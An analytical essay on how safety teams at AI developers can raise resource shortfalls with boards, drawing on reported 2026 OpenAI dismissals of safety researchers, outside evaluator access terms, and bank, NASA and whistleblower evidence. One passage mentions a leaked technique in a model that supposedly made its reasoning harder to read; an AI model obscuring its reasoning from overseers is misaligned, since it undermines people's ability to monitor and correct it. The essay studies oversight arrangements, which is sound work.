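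Sutskever then changed sides and signed the call for Altman's return. He testified that he believed the company would otherwise be destroyed, and he called the move a "Hail Mary", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Altman returned four days after his dismissal. In these accounts, the threat to the company caused the reversal, and nobody had shown the 52 pages to be false.

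Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. Transformer reports that the review concluded Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which doesn't mean the board had no right to remove him. Trust and safety are also harder to separate than the review's finding suggests, because Murati's complaint about the safety board involved both. Transformer adds that, according to the Washington Post, employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Employees with similar stories may therefore have kept quiet.

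A team with a shortfall can avoid some of these weaknesses. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had relied on second-hand knowledge and had not checked some claims with the people they concerned. He has since come to see first-hand knowledge as critical in such matters. The cyber team's log is first-hand, and the executive can correct it before the directors see it. The team would also be asking only for eleven more days, which directors can grant or refuse without risking the company's collapse. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss the chief executive. He later called the process rushed, and it left the board with little support for its decision when staff demanded reasons.

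### Three dismissals in 2026

Most employees have far less power than Sutskever and lose more if they misjudge the rules. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Their dispute was about outside contacts and sensitive information, not resources, but it shows what can happen when staff and management disagree about what the rules are.

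In September a news site published details of a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that supposedly made the model's reasoning harder to read. Suspecting a leak, the security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. They deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

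Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation. Korbak had also complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job."

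Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, he shared a version with Greenblatt that left out company secrets. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem.

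Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they made public on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that they followed the working norms of the time. Staff were still developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was going on. They also mention rumours about a "shared board-level memo", which nobody at the company had raised with them, so they had no chance to respond.

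OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a note quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said that the decisions had nothing to do with safety concerns, that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

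Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have found serious misconduct that it can't properly describe in public. Its trade secret policies may also have been clear while its rules for dealing with outside investigators were not. A company can fairly object to disappearing messages, since they destroy the record of whether an employee followed the rules. Korbak replied that people throughout Silicon Valley regard such messages as basic security.

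Balesni's contact with the board member matters most for anyone thinking of taking a shortfall to a director. OpenAI hasn't publicly given it as a reason for his dismissal. By his account, he checked with his managers and understood that senior people supported his work, but he doesn't cite a written rule that permitted the contact. When a practice depends on senior people's goodwill, an employee can't easily prove it was allowed once they change their minds.

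Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team, alleges more directly that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he calls a pretext. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports his claim and finds it credible. If it is true, he lost his job for approaching directors privately. A rule naming the director to contact would have made such a dismissal harder to defend.

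### What unclear rules do to the people who stay

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, he is in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey from before and after the dismissals. OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms. The fear he describes would be reasonable whichever side is right, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. The safest course is then to say less to everyone, including directors.

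A resource shortfall is especially easy to keep quiet about. Someone who discovers a dangerous flaw may feel obliged to speak up whatever the consequences, but a head of testing who knows only that the test was too small can tell herself that the model is probably fine.

OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing anyone's dismissal. The three asked it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and thezvi thinks the quality of those rules will be a key early test. Anthropic published one such rule in October 2026, when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access". Anthropic's employees should share information with METR except in listed categories, which include the design of its models. They can still misjudge a document, but they know talking to METR is allowed. A rule for the board could be just as short. It would name the director to contact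 about a reduced test, list the information to leave out, and include a promise that nobody will suffer for using the route in good faith.

In the 29 October letter that Constantin describes, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three people dismissed had shared and why that justified dismissal, and wanted answers by 13 November.

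On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. This eased one of the researchers' worries, that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with such organisations. But critics say the assessors have too little contact with staff. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

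One of the four, Apollo Research, has described its terms in detail. If an employee approaches its assessors without advance approval, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they may publish what staff tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they may disclose that it declined.

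These terms are tolerable for an open dispute over three days of chip time, because management already knows about the dispute and should have a chance to answer. They are much less suitable for a tester whose manager has told her to record an unfinished test as finished. Without advance approval, she would have to let the company know before she could explain the problem to Apollo. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

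## Does direct access to the board change outcomes?

Nobody appears to have compared AI developers whose safety teams can reach the board with developers whose teams can't. There are only a few such companies, and their arrangements are too new to compare. The nearest evidence comes from banks in the 2007–2008 financial crisis, company hotlines and disaster investigations. It mostly measures profits, lawsuits and accidents, so it doesn't show whether going to the board would get a safety team more time for testing.

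### Bank risk officers in the financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer is in much the same position as a safety team, because the chief executive may want growth while the officer wants limits. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whether banks performed better in the crisis when this officer reported to the board. The study collected data on 372 US banks, but this comparison covers only 85 because smaller banks rarely disclosed the reporting line. It compared banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 by their reporting line in 2006, adjusting for differences in size, capital and lending.

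A $100 investment in the average bank among these 85 would have been worth $74 at the end. According to the statistical model, the same investment in an otherwise similar bank would have been worth about $98 if the bank's risk officer reported to the board, and about $46 if the officer reported to the chief executive. Profits followed the same pattern.

It seems unlikely that a reporting line alone could save half a bank's value. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. The other 72 had another arrangement or no such officer. If one of the seven did 70 points better than the other six for an unrelated reason, such as selling its mortgages early, it would raise the group's average by ten points.

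The same study gives reason to doubt that formal structures help much by themselves. Banks whose risk officer sat on the executive board did no better than others. Banks with a separate risk committee did worse, unless the committee met more than about six times a year. The average committee met four times. Only about twenty of the 85 banks had such a committee, so the six-meeting threshold is uncertain. Still, an AI developer's safety committee may not make a difference if it meets only once a quarter.

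*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) used more data but didn't examine the reporting line. It scored the risk management of 72 large US bank holding companies each year from 1995 to 2010. The score rose if the bank had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive, and if the officer was well paid compared with colleagues. It also rose if the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and met more often than average.

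Ellul and Yerramilli compared these scores with "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Tail risk was 4.7 percent for the average bank. When they compared each bank with itself over time, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score (a substantial but not extreme improvement) was associated with a tail risk of about 4.1 percent instead. When they compared different banks with one another, the same rise was associated with a smaller reduction, to about 4.4 percent.

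Banks with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. It is less clear why. High scores were linked to smaller holdings of the risky mortgage securities at the heart of the crisis, but that link largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the very biggest banks, so it may not explain the difference.

### Do careful banks simply choose strong risk officers?

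Suppose a cautious chief executive lends only to customers who can repay, and also likes having a strong risk officer. The bank survives a crisis because its loans are sound, and it would have survived even if the risk officer had done nothing. Researchers would still find that banks with strong risk officers did better.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade and didn't improve it more than other banks did. Their losses apparently hadn't changed their attitude to risk.

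Comparing each bank with itself over time removes any permanent difference of this kind, but not a change in the bank's attitude to risk. For example, after a scare, a bank might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli tried further statistical methods and concluded that such changes can't explain their whole result, though they consider the two explanations very difficult to separate. Aebi and colleagues couldn't do the same, because they knew of nothing that changed a bank's reporting line without also affecting the bank in other ways.

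A comparison of AI developers would have the same problem, because a company that gives its head of testing direct access to the board would probably have given her more chips anyway.

At least one later study is less encouraging. In a 2017 study of 157 large US banks between 1995 and 2010, the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that banks used more new and risky derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. They suggested that traders policed themselves less once somebody else had that job. The study is about appointing the officer, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding about reporting lines. But it fits an awkward fact in Ellul and Yerramilli's data. All the banks they studied had a chief risk officer by 2008, compared with 40 percent in 1994.

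### Why a silent hotline can be a bad sign

Listed companies in the United States must give employees a confidential way to report accounting problems, and most of these companies also use it to take other complaints. Stubben and Welch (2020, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 of these companies, with data running to at least 2017. Companies that received more reports later had fewer serious lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts.

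*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures for an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9 percent less in settlements the next year. Over three years, it was associated with 6.9 percent fewer lawsuits and 20.4 percent less in settlements.

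Every large company has problems, so a hotline that gets no calls may mean that employees don't know about it or don't trust it. Companies with weaker governance and more signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less. Internal Auditor quotes Stubben and Welch as also finding lower use at fast-growing companies and those with weak internal controls. AI developers are growing very fast, so a director who sees no complaints about resources should talk to a few testers before concluding that they have enough.

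This evidence has the same weakness as the bank studies. Managers who encourage complaints may also treat staff and customers better, and so attract fewer lawsuits. Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag* notes that the analysis controlled for company size and industry, but those controls don't account for differences in how people manage.

The study also contains little evidence about resource shortfalls. About 55 percent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8 percent concerned workplace safety. The reports went to management, so the results don't show what happens when directors receive reports.

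A hotline also needs staff. NAVEX, which supplied the data and sells hotline systems, advises directors who see more reports to ask whether the compliance team has enough resources to investigate them. This advice is sound, although it also serves NAVEX's business interests.

### Columbia

Unlike averages, case studies can show why a warning failed. But investigators study disasters, so we hear much less about warnings that worked.

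The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam from its fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the wing, but the shuttle's managers turned the requests down.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed the loss of the shuttle Columbia on NASA's organisation as much as on the foam that hit the shuttle's wing. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission had called for a safety office independent of the programmes it oversaw, with a head who reported directly to NASA's administrator. NASA created an office at headquarters that July. This gave safety staff a senior representative, but the office's head had no direct authority over safety work in the rest of the agency, and that work still depended on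 other programmes and centres for money.

In 1990 government auditors pointed out that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from the activities they checked. NASA did not centralise the funding. In 1999 an assessment team found that the safety organisation still wasn't independent enough, and in 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety function one of "three keys" needed to approve a launch. These reports went to NASA itself, so the problem was hardly a lack of access to the people in charge.

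Outside overseers can also miss a problem. Congress created a safety advisory panel for NASA in 1967, after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground. In 1996 the panel reviewed a contract that moved much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company, and concluded that the effort had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later the assessment team was far more worried about the "slimmed down, contractor-run operation".

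Budget cuts and deadlines made all this worse. John Logsdon, one of the accident investigators, said in remarks broadcast by PBS that the shuttle programme lost 40 percent of its budget and 40 percent of its workforce during the 1990s. The schedule for building the International Space Station added pressure to keep flying. The investigators also doubted that Congress and the White House had given NASA enough money to operate the shuttle safely. If they were right, NASA's leaders could not have fixed the whole shortage themselves. The board of an AI developer is usually better placed, because it can tell management to move chips from one department to another.

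The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The safety office would get its own resources and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," investigator Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick. An AI developer could copy the launch check by requiring the head of testing to confirm before each release that the promised tests are complete.

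The investigators also told NASA to keep to a flight schedule that matched its resources. This helps an understaffed team more than a right to complain would, because the launch date then depends on when the team can finish its work.

NASA set up an independent engineering authority and flew the shuttle Discovery in July 2005. BTW Media reports that an independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight. Those 15 required only a detailed plan for the engineering authority, rather than the authority itself. Discovery shed another large piece of foam on that flight, and NASA paused flights again to redesign the tank.

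The shuttles made 22 flights after the Columbia accident without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that NASA's new organisation made them safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more without a loss. It had also started inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so nobody can attribute the record to the new organisation alone.

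### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had risk limits, risk committees and a chief risk officer, but still lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 on a single client, Archegos Capital Management. The private investment firm had borrowed heavily to bet on a few companies' shares, and couldn't pay when their prices fell that March.

The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's directors, who published its report in July 2021. The firm found no fraud and concluded that the bank's systems had detected the danger. Archegos had been exceeding its risk limits since 2020, and a committee responsible for risky clients discussed it in September 2020 and again in early March 2021. Staff wanted Archegos to accept stricter collateral terms, which would have protected the bank, but Archegos kept putting off the conversation. In the two weeks before the collapse, the bank paid Archegos about $2.4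 billion that it was entitled to under the old terms.

The investigators linked these failures to staffing. Cost cuts and departures had left the risk function with too few experienced people, and junior staff lacked the standing to challenge the business. According to the report, the head of the investment bank and the head of risk for the whole group didn't know about the exposure until days before Archegos defaulted.

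Direct access to the board would have helped only if somebody had used it. The people who saw the figures treated them as a problem to manage with the client and didn't tell the most senior executives, let alone the directors. A rule that automatically reported repeated breaches upwards would have been more useful than a right to speak to the board. The case also shows that a shortage of risk staff can suppress the warnings that would reveal it, so directors who wait for an overstretched team to complain may find out too late.

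### HBOS and Paul Moore

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. The bank came close to collapse in 2008 and needed a rescue. In evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, Moore said he had told the board that HBOS was growing too fast and that its culture discouraged challenge. He also said that he had been unable to get a warning to slow down properly recorded in the minutes, and that his replacement came from sales and had never been a risk manager.

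Crosby rejected the allegations, though he resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator as soon as they became public. HBOS had earlier asked the accountancy firm KPMG to investigate, and KPMG did not accept that Moore had lost his job for doing it too vigorously. Moore pointed out that KPMG was also the bank's auditor. He had settled his employment claim on confidential terms, so no tribunal decided who was right.

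It is also uncertain whether listening to Moore would have saved the bank. Much of his work concerned how branches sold products to ordinary customers, while the largest losses came from corporate lending. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that HBOS's risk function had been weak and that its board had failed to challenge a reckless strategy. These findings support Moore's general complaint but don't prove that he foresaw what would go wrong.

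Whichever account is true, the chief executive could remove the person responsible for warning the directors about the chief executive's strategy. Large American banks now have a rule that the board must approve such a dismissal. That rule would at least have made the directors hear both sides first, though it would have helped Moore less if they had agreed with Crosby.

### When reaching the directors is not enough

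Directors have to understand what a warning means. In about 69 percent of Ellul and Yerramilli's yearly observations, no independent director on the risk committee had experience in finance. AI developers have this problem to differing degrees. A computer scientist has chaired OpenAI's safety committee, while the two members of Anthropic's committee come from the drug industry and government.

But expertise may not make directors more cautious. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more financially experienced directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. They cite research by Minton and colleagues linking such expertise to more risk-taking before the crisis. Directors who have spent their careers building AI products might likewise understand the significance of a missing test and still want the release. A board needs at least one person who knows how to judge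 evidence of danger and has no stake in the launch.

AI developers share HBOS's weakness more fully, because management usually controls safety staff's pay, careers and budgets. A head of testing who embarrasses an executive in front of the board may soon have to ask that same executive for chips.

A warning can also reach the right people without forcing them to make a decision, as happened at NASA. Staff feedback on Anthropic's Risk Reports has the same weakness, because directors receive it after management has decided. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, which makes it much closer to NASA's proposed third key. If a board requires promised tests to be finished before release, the safety team doesn't have to ask for help, because management has to request an exception to release without them.

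Direct access is least likely to help when the board agrees with management's risk-taking. Aebi and colleagues suggest that before the crisis, directors pushed some banks to take risks that investors liked, although another study they cite found that banks with more independent boards did better. Directors of AI developers face similar pressure from investors and competitors, and some also run the companies they oversee. If they think a faster release is worth leaving a test unfinished, a clearer report from the safety team may not change their minds. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit parent could make a difference, because neither exists to maximise profit. No public case yet shows either delaying a release because a safety team was short of resources.
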